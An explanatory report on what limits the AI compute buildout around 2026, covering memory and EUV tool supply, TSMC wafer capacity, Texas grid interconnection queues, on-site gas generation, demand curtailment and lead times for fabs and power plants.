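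The podcast's host asked whether AI agents that work alone for hours could use slower memory, which would provide up to four times as many bits per wafer. Patel doubted it, saying that Anthropic could already offer a slower and much cheaper version of its models on existing chips, but that customers prefer speed because the most valuable work is usually urgent. That preference could weaken if the price difference grew, but today's accelerators would still be poorly suited to slow memory.

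### Ordinary memory competes for the same wafers

Memory makers can switch DRAM lines between HBM and ordinary memory, although HBM requires extra tools for the vias. They have reason to make whichever earns more per wafer. If HBM takes three times the area per bit, it must sell for three times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue, and more to cover the cost of stacking. Patel put ordinary memory at $3 to $4 a gigabyte before the shortage and about $12 in March 2026. To match that revenue, HBM would have needed to sell for about $10 a gigabyte at the earlier price and $36 at the later one.

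Memory makers kept shifting wafers to HBM because it used to be more profitable than ordinary memory. In 2026, ordinary memory became so expensive that its profit margins matched or exceeded those on HBM, which makers had already contracted to sell at fixed prices. Chiam and colleagues expected that AI companies would have to pay more in the 2027 contracts if they wanted more HBM. Making more HBM would in turn make ordinary memory scarcer and more expensive. That would also raise the cost of AI systems, because the servers around the accelerators use a lot of ordinary memory. A processor in a Rubin rack has 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as in the previous generation.

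Memory makers were also slow to build. They lost money in 2023 and stopped adding factories, Patel said, and didn't start again until well into the price rise. New factories won't add much supply before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron has bought a factory in Taiwan that used to make older kinds of chips.

By October the shortage had made SK Hynix very profitable. SK Hynix (2026) reported an operating margin of 80% for the third quarter and said it expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. It called its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and its average DRAM price had risen by more than a quarter in three months, according to 이's *SK하이닉스, 'AI 고점론' 실적으로 깼다…2029년까지 메모리 '완판'*. SK Hynix had also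 settled HBM prices and volumes for 2027, and said the prices reflected the higher value of HBM4.

SK Hynix benefits if customers believe memory is scarce, and some of its figures are less firm than they sound. "Sold out" includes volumes still under negotiation, while signed long-term contracts cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers who expect to receive only part of an order also have a reason to order more than they need, although SK Hynix says the requests reflect real purchasing plans. The price rise is stronger evidence of a shortage, because customers paid the higher prices.

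### How many EUV tools a gigawatt needs

Both leading-edge logic and modern DRAM need ASML's EUV tools. Patel calculated how many of these tools it takes to make a gigawatt of Rubin chips each year. He presumably meant a gigawatt of facility power, since he was talking about data-center capacity.

A gigawatt needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers from the 5-nanometer family and 170,000 DRAM wafers. Each N3 wafer passes through an EUV tool about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers need fewer passes each, about five on average, and bring the total to roughly 2 million. A tool exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

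75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 tools per gigawatt

Patel rounds this to 3.5 tools. At $300 million to $400 million each, they cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished gigawatt costs about $50 billion.

EUV tools last for many years, so chip output depends on the total number in use, not the number ASML ships in a year. Patel counted 250 to 300 at the start of 2026. He expected ASML to make about 70 that year and just over 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. If all of them made AI chips, they could produce 200 gigawatts of chips a year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week in 2030, which would use about a quarter of that capacity.

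ASML has since planned a faster expansion. DonanımHaber's *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor* (2026) gives about 65 standard EUV tools for 2026, 85 for 2027 and 110 for 2028, compared with 44 in 2025. Starting from 275 tools and assuming that output stays at 110 a year after 2028, the same calculation gives:

| Year-end | New tools | Tools in use | Gigawatts of AI chips a year, if AI gets all tools | If AI gets half |
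|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 97 | 49 |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 121 | 61 |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 153 | 76 |
| 2029 | 110 | 645 | 184 | 92 |
| 2030 | 110 | 755 | 216 | 108 |

The figure of 75 wafers an hour may be much too low. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour and the next one, due in early 2027, at 260. Real production is slower, because many layers need more light than the rating is based on and older tools can't match the new ones. But if the average tool ran at even half of today's rated speed, a gigawatt of chips would need only 2.2 tools, and 755 tools could make enough chips for about 340 gigawatts a year. Patel said he was ignoring speed improvements for simplicity. The number of passes per wafer could also rise or fall as chip designs change.

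Both versions of the calculation give far more than the industry now produces, so EUV tools probably weren't what held back AI chips in 2026. N3 capacity was a much tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made about 400,000 N3 wafers in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 1.6 million a year. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 60% of that annual output would make about 17 gigawatts of Rubin-class chips, and 86% would make 25. Blackwell chips from the 5-nanometer lines would add to that.

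Based on the same figure of 55,000 wafers, a quarter of the phone wafers would yield 2 gigawatts instead of 3.5. SemiAnalysis seems to assume around 350,000 Rubin GPUs per gigawatt, which is closer to Nvidia's own figure than to the 200,000 used above.

Patel expected ASML to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029, once chipmakers had built the cleanrooms to hold more tools. ASML's statements suggest this could happen sooner. In April 2026 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, promised that ASML would not become the industry's bottleneck, but in October he acknowledged that its supply would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). ASML is considering making perhaps a dozen more tools a year than the 110 it has planned. It now asks for large down payments and will raise prices from 2027,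 according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment* (2026). Patel had said in March that ASML never raised prices by more than its machines improved.

Logic and memory makers compete for the same tools. Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), and ASML expects its sales to them to rise by about 75% in 2026.

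Sources disagree about how fast ASML could expand if it tried harder. Patel argues that its suppliers, such as the German optics company Zeiss, employ small numbers of highly specialized people. Fouquet says that Zeiss and the other suppliers are not the limit. ASML knows its suppliers better than Patel does, but it has an interest in reassuring investors.

Chipmakers could respond to a shortage of EUV tools by going back to 7-nanometer processes, which can work without them. The podcast's host said that Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometer chip from 2020, does about a third as many operations per second as a Blackwell-generation chip at the same numerical precision. Patel replied that the gap is much wider in practice, because large models run on many chips and lose time whenever data move between them. On some models, he said, Blackwell is about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper generation,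 which includes the H100. But Hopper and Blackwell use the same process family, so that speedup comes more from better design and networking than from finer circuits. Patel accepted that some of those improvements would work on 7-nanometer chips, and that companies might build such chips if they needed compute badly enough.

### Outbidding phones and PCs

All these limits depend on how much of the world's chip production goes to AI. AI companies can raise their share by paying more, and have done so. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its record capital budget to higher prices for memory and other components, according to Tom's Hardware. Patel estimates that memory accounts for about 30% of the big technology companies' capital spending in 2026.

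Phone makers find it harder to pay higher memory prices. An iPhone has about 12 gigabytes of DRAM, so a rise from $4 to $12 a gigabyte adds roughly $100 to its cost. In cheap phones, memory is a larger share of the cost and the profit is smaller. Patel expected phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026, and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. In the same month, his colleagues at SemiAnalysis gave as their main forecast a fall of only 10% to 15% in consumer devices. C.C. Wei confirmed in October that more expensive components were hurting consumer markets, according to UDN's *AI晶片需求強勁 魏哲家：上修今年全年營收增幅至44%* (2026). TSMC's revenue from phones still rose 10% in the third quarter from the previous quarter and made up 21% of the company's total, as Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026) reports.

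Memory offers the most room for shifting production from other products to AI. Consumer devices use more than half of all DRAM, according to Patel. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free 7% of the world's DRAM, equal in bits to nearly 80% of the year's demand for HBM. But HBM needs three to four times the wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would yield only 20% to 27% of that demand. With the 10% fall they thought more likely, the gain would be about 8% to 11%. Memory makers had also expected weaker consumer sales and probably included some of that gain in their plans.

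AI companies will soon have few leading-edge logic wafers left to take from other buyers. If total N3 output stayed the same, raising their share from 60% to 86% would give them 43% more wafers, but raising it from 86% to 100% would add only another 16%. Outbidding other buyers can make the supply of AI chips grow rapidly for a few years while total production grows slowly. Once AI companies have most of the wafers, that supply can grow only as fast as the industry adds capacity or gets more computing from each wafer.

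How much chipmaking capacity the industry adds depends partly on electricity. After earlier gluts, chipmakers and ASML don't want to expand for demand that may not appear. Janardan Menon, an analyst at Jefferies, told Khaleej Times that limits on data-center expansion, such as a lack of power, could hurt ASML. If chipmakers expect AI companies to run out of power, they may order fewer tools, and chips could then stay scarce even after more power becomes available.

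## How does electricity limit the chips that can be switched on?

A power shortage for AI can mean any of four things. A country may generate too little electricity over a whole year. It may have too few power plants to meet demand in its busiest hours. It may have enough plants but lack the lines to bring power to a particular data center. Or a utility may have agreed to build the lines, but equipment such as transformers may arrive late.

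| Shortage | Measured in | What relieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy over the year | Terawatt-hours | More fuel, or plants that run for more hours |
| Capacity at peak hours | Gigawatts across a region | More plants or batteries, or less demand at the peak |
| Delivery to a site | Gigawatts at one substation | New lines, or a site with spare ones |
| Equipment | Units delivered per year | More factory output of transformers, switchgear and turbines |

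Suppose a region's power plants can produce 80 gigawatts, and its customers use 50 gigawatts on average and 75 at the yearly peak. Over a year, the plants could generate 263 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) more than customers use, enough for 30 one-gigawatt data centers. But at the peak, only 5 gigawatts are spare. If the lines to one site can carry only 200 more megawatts, a data center there can draw at most 200 megawatts, and it cannot draw any power until its transformer arrives.

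The total energy available over a year is the least scarce part of the electricity supply. Data centers of all kinds use around 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Ostrovsky estimates that AI uses a few percent of American electricity, well below the 12% used by air conditioning.

Capacity at peak hours is tighter. In 2025, PJM, which runs the grid from Chicago to New Jersey, could not buy as much future generating capacity as it expected to need, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). The plants that serve the peak run less the rest of the time. In 2024, 42% of the capacity on the main Texas grid went unused half the time.

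According to Works in Progress, the decisive shortage is in delivering electricity. When transmission lines are full, a grid operator has to run an expensive plant nearby while a cheaper one farther away sits idle. This congestion and other inefficiencies cost the United States $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before. Equipment shortages also cause delays. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* reports that waits for large transformers have grown from months to years, and that gas turbines and engines are even harder to get.

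### How a data center joins the grid

A new data center changes the flow of power on lines far from its own site, so the grid operator has to check that none of them will overload. The check, known as an interconnection study, goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer applies, and the operator adds the project to a computer model of the grid at peak demand.
2. If a line or transformer overloads in the model, the operator works out which upgrades would fix it and what they would cost.
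3. The developer sees the bill and decides whether to go on. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this stage.
4. The operator designs the physical connection and quotes a price for that too.
5. If the developer accepts, the two sign an agreement and the utility starts to build.

Agreements signed in 2023 took a median of 34 months from application to signature, and construction came after that. These figures, from Works in Progress, mainly cover power plants, which have their own queue, but data centers go through a similar process.

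Withdrawals are a large part of the problem. Suppose a line can carry 900 megawatts and already carries 700 at the peak. Project A asks for 150 megawatts, and project B, next in the queue, asks for 100. The operator has to assume that A will go ahead, so adding B would bring the total to 950 megawatts, and B must pay for a bigger line. If A then withdraws, the total with B is 800 megawatts and the old line is enough. The operator has to redo B's study, and perhaps the studies of everyone behind B.

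A restudy can also raise costs. In a case Works in Progress calls extreme, a restudy raised a wind farm's bill for grid upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million after it was already running. Developers who can't predict their costs or waiting time apply for more sites than they need, which makes the queue longer and the studies less reliable. Jeff Billo of the Texas grid operator said some people call this a "study doom loop", according to KEDT's *ERCOT to update planning process for connecting data centers, other large loads* (2026).

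### Why the queue in Texas overstates demand

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that supplies about 90% of the state's electricity. Around the end of 2024, large users had asked it for 63 gigawatts. Fourteen months later, the figure was 233 gigawatts, according to BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests*. Their requests passed 438 gigawatts in June 2026, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026), and reached 474 gigawatts in late July, according to KEDT's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026).

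The highest demand ever recorded on that grid was 85.5 gigawatts, in August 2023, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy, grid regulators are close* (2026). A more recent article, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026), puts the record at a little over 90 gigawatts. The requests come to more than five times either figure.

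Chip supply alone rules out most of these projects. About 90% of the 474 gigawatts, or 427 gigawatts, is for data centers. At TSMC's late-2025 rate of N3 production, 86% of the wafers would make about 25 gigawatts of Rubin-class chips a year. Filling the Texas data centers would take all of those chips for 17 years. At Dylan Patel's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, the data centers would cost over $21 trillion.

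The queue grew so long because, until ERCOT changed its process in 2026, a company only had to fill out a form to join. A developer who wants one gigawatt and doesn't know which utility will be quickest can apply for a gigawatt in each of five places, which adds five gigawatts to the queues for one real project. Speculators also apply, hoping to sell their place in the queue or their site. Of the 233 gigawatts in the queue in early 2026, about 128 had no studies for ERCOT to review, and only about 7.5 had connected.

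This also happens outside Texas. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that in mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 gigawatts, 68% of them from developers who didn't control any land for the project.

Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Texas utility commission, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." Joshua Rhodes, a researcher at the University of Texas, suggested to KERA News that a project could be tested by checking whether its developer has land and financing and has ordered equipment (*As data centers flock to Texas, ERCOT tries to decide which projects*, 2026).

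But connections can still be scarce when the queue is inflated. In late 2025 Pandey and colleagues reported that developers were requesting tens of gigawatts in Texas every month, while barely more than one gigawatt had been approved in a year. According to KERA News, the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Houston Public Media that some projects had met every requirement and still waited for years. The queue is therefore a poor measure of demand, though its phantom projects do delay real ones.

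A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, now requires applicants to prove they control a site, disclose duplicate requests and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. It also sets a $100,000 fee, which seems too small to deter anyone with a serious chance of building. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI compute earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year, or about $100,000 every five minutes.

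ERCOT has also begun to study large projects in groups. In the example above, it would plan for A and B together and split the cost of the bigger line between them. The first group, Batch Zero, includes only projects that meet requirements such as having land and financing. ERCOT expects to publish the group's transmission plan in fall 2027. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue, which delayed Batch Zero, according to Walton's (2026) *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. ERCOT plans to report the audit's results on December 10.

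### What electricity costs compared with chips

If grid connections are scarce but electricity is not, companies may be able to pay for power that doesn't come through the grid. Ho, Edelman, You and Denain argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025, in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* collection) that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch AI, gives a reason to agree: energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

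At $60 per megawatt-hour, a year's electricity for a data center that draws one gigawatt of facility power costs about $526 million (8.76 million megawatt-hours × $60). Patel's $50 billion per gigawatt, spread over five years, is $10 billion a year before interest. Electricity is therefore 5% of the total, so doubling its price would raise the total by 5%. This slightly overstates electricity's share, because a data center seldom runs at full power and interest would raise the hardware's cost.

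How much a company would pay for power depends on whether it already has the chips. A gigawatt of chips in storage could earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year, so its owner would gain from switching them on even if electricity cost up to about $1,100 per megawatt-hour. That is roughly twenty times the assumed price. A company that hasn't yet bought the chips must also cover the hardware. If it expects $12 billion a year in revenue and $10 billion in hardware costs, it can pay up to $2 billion for power, or $228 per megawatt-hour. If it expects only $10 billion in revenue, it would have nothing left for power. Pandey and colleagues made their revenue estimate before Rubin chips shipped. Rubin chips should earn more per gigawatt because they do more computing per watt.

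### Generating power on site

xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, showed how fast a company could go without the grid. Its first Memphis data center could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines, according to Works in Progress. It rented turbines and truck-mounted engines instead of waiting for new ones, and had 140 megawatts running in 122 days. Other companies followed. By the end of 2025, twelve suppliers had each won orders for more than 400 megawatts of on-site gas generation at American data centers, according to Pandey and colleagues.

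Many companies run on their own on-site turbines until the grid connection is ready. They then keep the turbines as backup, which saves the cost of diesel generators.

Pandey and colleagues give the cost of each kind of gas generator, and Vernon, in *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, estimates the cost of solar power with batteries:

| Source | Cost per kilowatt | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
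| Aeroderivative turbines (jet engines adapted to make electricity) | $1,700–2,000 | Waste fuel below full load; factories heavily booked |
| Industrial gas turbines | $1,500–1,800 | Less efficient and slower to start |
| Piston engines | $1,700–2,000 | Many small units to maintain |
| Fuel cells running on natural gas | $3,000–4,000 | High price; cells last only five or six years |
| Solar with batteries | About $7,000 | High price; needs a lot of land and some backup generation |

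Aeroderivative turbines take only two to four weeks to install. They reach full power in 5 to 10 minutes, so they also make good backup later on. Piston engines use less fuel than turbines at partial load and cope better with heat and dust. But a 2-gigawatt plant would need 400 engines of 5 megawatts each, even without spares, and servicing each one every 2,000 hours would mean more than 30 services a week. Fuel cells don't burn their gas, so they cause almost no air pollution apart from carbon dioxide and get permits more easily. The most fuel-efficient choice is a combined-cycle plant, which uses a turbine's exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, but a large one takes about two years to build even after the equipment arrives.

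Vernon's solar estimate is for a 100-megawatt data center in Yuma, Arizona, and includes a federal tax credit. The site needs 526 megawatts of panels, and generators supply 1% of its electricity. In San Antonio, where sunshine is less reliable, it would need 851 megawatts of panels. The $7,000 is per kilowatt of data-center power, while the gas prices are per kilowatt of generator. A gas plant also needs spare generators and fuel.

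The spares are necessary because a lone power plant has to match the reliability of a whole grid. The American grid supplies power 99.93% of the time, which leaves about six hours of outages a year. For a data center that draws 200 megawatts in total, Pandey and colleagues suggest nine 30-megawatt turbines, or 270 megawatts of capacity. Seven carry the load, the eighth starts if one fails, and the ninth fills in when another is down for maintenance.

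At the same ratio, a one-gigawatt data center needs 1.35 gigawatts of turbines. These cost about $2.5 billion, or $500 million a year if the company writes them off over five years, like the chips. A simple turbine burns about 10 million British thermal units (BTU) of gas per megawatt-hour, so if gas costs $4 per million BTU, fuel adds $350 million a year. The total of $850 million a year is about $325 million more than grid power at $60 per megawatt-hour, but it raises the overall cost of the data center by only 3%. Maintenance and interest would add to the cost.

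The revenue from starting early can easily cover the difference. Pandey and colleagues estimate that running 200 megawatts six months sooner brings in $1 billion to $1.2 billion. The nine turbines would cost about half that. Pandey and colleagues also observe that the supplier who can promise early delivery tends to win the order, whatever the machine's other merits. Meta's plant in Ohio combines three models of turbine with piston engines, apparently because those were what its supplier could get in time.

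However, outbidding other buyers may not work for the whole industry. When factories are fully booked, with waits of one to three years for many new turbines, a higher bid mostly moves one buyer ahead of another. It adds to the total power supply only if manufacturers expand or someone finds generators that would otherwise have stood idle.

### Switching off at the peak

A data center could also get a grid connection sooner if it agreed to use less electricity in the few hours when the grid is short of power. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., Duke University, 2025) estimated that the American grid could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power plants if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity in those hours, as Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* reports. That is more than twice the 30 gigawatts that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw.

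The method starts from hourly records of demand. It treats the highest past demand in each region as the most that the region's plants can serve, adds a constant new load to every hour, and counts how much of the new load would have to switch off to stay below the old peak. Suppose the old peak was 100 gigawatts and the new load is 10. Whenever other demand exceeds 90 gigawatts, the new users have to cut back:

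| Other demand | Hours a year | Cut needed | Energy given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 GW | 20 | 2 GW | 40 GWh |
| 95 GW | 15 | 5 GW | 75 GWh |
| 98 GW | 5 | 8 GW | 40 GWh |

The new users give up 155 of the 87,600 gigawatt-hours they would otherwise use, or 0.18%. The grid could therefore take slightly more than 10 gigawatts before the cuts reached 0.25%.

For a single data center, 0.25% of a year is 22 hours at zero power, or 44 hours at half power. A one-gigawatt data center that earns $12 billion a year would lose about $30 million in revenue during those hours, but it would lose $12 billion if it waited a year for a connection. A data center with its own turbines could run them during those hours and lose even less.

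The 76 gigawatts measures spare capacity at power plants. Power lines may not be able to carry that electricity to the places where companies want to build, and delivery capacity is scarcer than generating capacity. Plant owners also use the months when demand is low for repairs, so some of the spare capacity isn't available. New factories, electric cars and heat pumps will compete with data centers for the rest.

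The rules are another obstacle. *Power Access for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that grid studies assume everything draws power at once, and that no framework rewards large consumers for cutting demand when power is scarce. A data center that promised to cut back could therefore face the same upgrades and wait as one that didn't. Texas has started to change this with Batch Zero, which includes a route for customers who let ERCOT reduce their power when local lines are full.

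Companies also need software that can slow or move the work without losing it. Some requests to AI models can go to a data center in another region if a short delay doesn't matter. But eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* cautions that data centers still need steady power even with this flexibility. Ostrovsky notes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

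### Permits, pipelines and neighbors

Gas generators need an air permit, which can take a year or more even in Texas. Pandey and colleagues report that permitting delayed one of the gigawatt-scale data centers Oracle is building for Stargate. They say they predicted the delay from the permit process three weeks before Bloomberg reported it. Epoch AI describes Stargate as a $500 billion initiative, so the project had plenty of money. But a company can't legally pay a regulator to decide faster, though it can get a turbine sooner by bidding more.

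Companies can sometimes choose their regulator, though. xAI built near the Tennessee-Mississippi border, and when Tennessee didn't issue a permit in time, the company put a gigawatt-scale power plant on the Mississippi side.

The permits are meant to limit air pollution. The turbines at xAI's first Memphis data center reportedly lacked pollution controls. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen lung disease, spiked in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed the turbines.

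Opposition can also stop projects that have money and equipment. Texas Governor Greg Abbott froze new grid approvals for data centers in August 2026, and in September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for them. The agency resumed issuing permits in mid-November, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. By then Abbott had lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws. In Virginia, Loudoun County's board voted in September to pause new data center applications, Data Center Dynamics reported.

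On-site generation also moves part of the problem from power lines to gas pipelines. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, estimates that AI's demand for electricity will require 10% to 20% more American gas production, and that new export terminals will add about the same amount of demand. According to the report, the country is technically capable of producing this much gas, but regulation is the main obstacle, so a company can't solve the problem just by paying more for gas.

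When thousands of chips start or stop a calculation together, a data center's power demand can change by megawatts in less than a second. A small off-grid power plant has little spinning mass to absorb the change, so companies add batteries, flywheels or similar machines to keep power reliable. Large data centers can also disturb the public grid. Particle News' *Poll shows data center opposition is largely national not local* links AI's rapid power swings to a voltage disturbance in northern Virginia in July 2024.

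Evidence is mixed on how data centers affect other customers' bills. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that found growth in demand went along with lower retail prices at the state level, probably because utilities could spread their fixed costs over more sales. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise, or 19 percentage points, to data centers.

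Some observers blame PJM's forecasts more than data centers for higher prices. PJM pays power plants years ahead to be available for the demand it expects, and the cost of its yearly auction jumped from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in 2025. Texas relies less on forecasts to set prices, and its prices rose much less even though many data centers opened there. If the observers are right, households in PJM's area may be paying partly for data centers that nobody will build.

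## How long does each input take to expand?

A shortage of chips or power lasts until suppliers can add more. The lead time is the time from an order or decision to usable capacity, and the table divides it into waiting for equipment, permits and construction.

On TSMC's Q1 2026 earnings call, C.C. Wei gave the times for a new fab, or chip factory, in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) estimates the times for American fabs and new tools. The two-year figure for a gigawatt data center comes from the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. Pandey and colleagues give the times for gas generators as of December 2025, and the National Center for Energy Analytics gives the times for reactors and transmission lines. Dashes mark steps without a separate estimate.

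| Input | Wait for equipment | Permits | Construction and startup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New leading-edge fab in Taiwan | Overlaps with construction | – | 2–3 years to build, 1–2 to reach full output | 3–5 years |
| New leading-edge fab in the United States | Overlaps with construction | Can add years | About 3 years to build | 4–5 years |
| More tools in an existing fab | 12–18 months | – | 6–12 months | About 2 years |
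| Gigawatt data center | About 6 months for chips | – | – | About 2 years |
| Large combined-cycle gas plant | 2–4 years | A year or more | 2–2.5 years | 4–6 years |
| Small gas turbines | 1–3 years | A year or more | 2–4 weeks | 1–3 years |
| Piston engines | 12–18 months | A year or more | Up to 10 months | 15–24 months |
| Fuel cells | – | Easier than for turbines | Weeks | – |
| New reactor or long transmission line | – | – | – | 5–10 years |

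A large gas plant takes about as long as a new fab. At the end of 2025, the three biggest turbine makers were taking orders for 2028 and 2029, and a large plant takes another two years or more to build and test once the turbines arrive.

The totals for small turbines and engines assume that permits and equipment orders overlap. Suppose a turbine takes 24 months to arrive, its air permit takes 12, and installation takes one. A developer who applies for the permit when ordering the turbine can start running it after 25 months. Waiting for the permit before ordering raises that to 37 months, but avoids the risk of paying for a turbine the developer may not be allowed to run.

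Construction times for data centers vary widely. xAI built its first in Memphis in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, should take four to five years. Large sites open one building at a time, so the first chips can run long before the last building is ready.

### Cleanrooms, tools and yield

TSMC is short of cleanrooms, and even a finished one takes time to equip. The company had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by April 2026 and plans to start volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to UDN. Installing and testing the tools therefore takes at least 15 months after the building is ready.

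Some of TSMC's projects look faster than the table suggests. For example, TSMC announced its extra N3 fab in Tainan only 15 to 20 months before volume production should start there. Construction alone normally takes two to three years, so TSMC had probably begun work on the site before the announcement.

Output keeps rising after production starts, as engineers find the causes of defects. Suppose a wafer holds 60 accelerator dies and half of them work at first. If engineers raise that share to 80%, each wafer yields 48 good dies instead of 30, so output rises by 60% without any new tools.

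The quickest way to add chipmaking capacity is to reuse existing fabs and tools. TSMC is converting 5-nanometer tools to N3 and closing two old fabs to make room for newer processes. Epoch AI compares upgrading a fab to reopening a closed nuclear plant such as Three Mile Island, because in both cases much of the slow construction is already done. But conversion takes capacity away from other chips, and the number of old fabs is limited.

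Chiam and colleagues report that memory makers also lack cleanroom space. Even with enough space, they would have to wait for EUV tools. Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, said in July that TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion because it arranges tools with suppliers well in advance. The shortfall ASML now expects makes expansion without bottlenecks less certain, at least for chipmakers that ordered late.

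A new production process takes longer than a new fab. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process, build the capacity and reach high volume. A startup or rival would have to go through most of these steps to compete with TSMC, even with unlimited money.

### Turbine blades, permits and land

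Gas turbines used to ship about 20 months after they were ordered. The wait is now much longer, partly because turbine blades are hard to make. Each blade is a single crystal of nickel alloy that must withstand extreme heat while spinning at high speed. Four companies make most of the West's supply of these blades, and they also make blades for jet engines. A large turbine's core weighs 300 to 500 tons and must travel on special barges, rail cars and trailers. Small turbines travel on ordinary trucks but need similar blades.

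The supply of piston engines is easier to expand because they run at lower temperatures and contain mostly ordinary iron, steel and aluminum. Many companies can also make the smaller ones, which are nearly the same as the diesel engines that data centers already use for backup.

Solar panels are plentiful. China makes about a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of them a year, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, and a one-gigawatt data center running only on solar needs four to seven gigawatts of panels. A year's production could supply 140 to 250 gigawatts of data centers, if there were enough batteries, land and workers. A one-gigawatt solar site with panels that turn to follow the sun might need 20,000 acres and 30,000 workers. Fixed panels might need only 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers, but each produces less electricity, so the site needs more of them.

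A transmission line needs a right-of-way, meaning permission to cross every piece of land on its route. It can't carry power until every section is finished, so a dispute with one landowner or county can delay the whole line. The National Center for Energy Analytics sees no clear way to build transmission lines much faster, but says that gas pipelines take far less time. This favors data centers that bring in gas and generate electricity on site.

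A labor shortage could slow the expansion of every input. The Dwarkesh Podcast reports that over 5,000 people work on the 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Abilene. At that ratio, building 100 gigawatts at once would take about 417,000 workers. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, so higher pay could probably attract enough people for a few years, though this would leave fewer workers for other construction.

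### Why suppliers are cautious

Turbine makers have already seen demand collapse twice. GE shipped more than 60 gigawatts of gas turbines in 2001, when utilities expected the internet to use huge amounts of electricity. Orders soon fell sharply. They recovered to about 20 gigawatts a year between 2006 and 2016, then dropped below 10 between 2017 and 2022. Siemens had similar ups and downs.

A factory can lose money even if it is fully booked for several years. Suppose one costs $1 billion and earns $125 million a year after running costs. Ignoring interest, it takes eight years to pay for itself. If demand collapses after four years, its owner loses $500 million. AI companies could remove that risk by paying an extra $125 million a year for those four years.

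The Dwarkesh Podcast argues that AI companies could afford to fund expansion for the whole turbine industry. It says the three largest turbine makers expect to sell about 100 gigawatts of turbines for $100 billion over five years, while spending about $5 billion a year on expansion and equipment across all their businesses. If buyers paid twice as much, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that spending. Power generation would rise from about 7% of a data center's cost to 14%.

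The 100-gigawatt figure seems low compared with the companies' production plans, but a higher figure would make the extra payment larger. More importantly, turbine makers can't use the money to expand unless the blade makers expand too. Blade makers are much smaller and would suffer most if demand fell. Paying more would therefore help only if the money reached the blade makers, preferably with orders that buyers couldn't cancel.

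TSMC has a similar problem with its customers' forecasts. If three companies each expect to win half the market, their orders add up to 150% of it. Wei said he believed what each customer told him, but "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC therefore plans for less than its customers request in total. It also checks the construction of data centers, including their buildings and racks, to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

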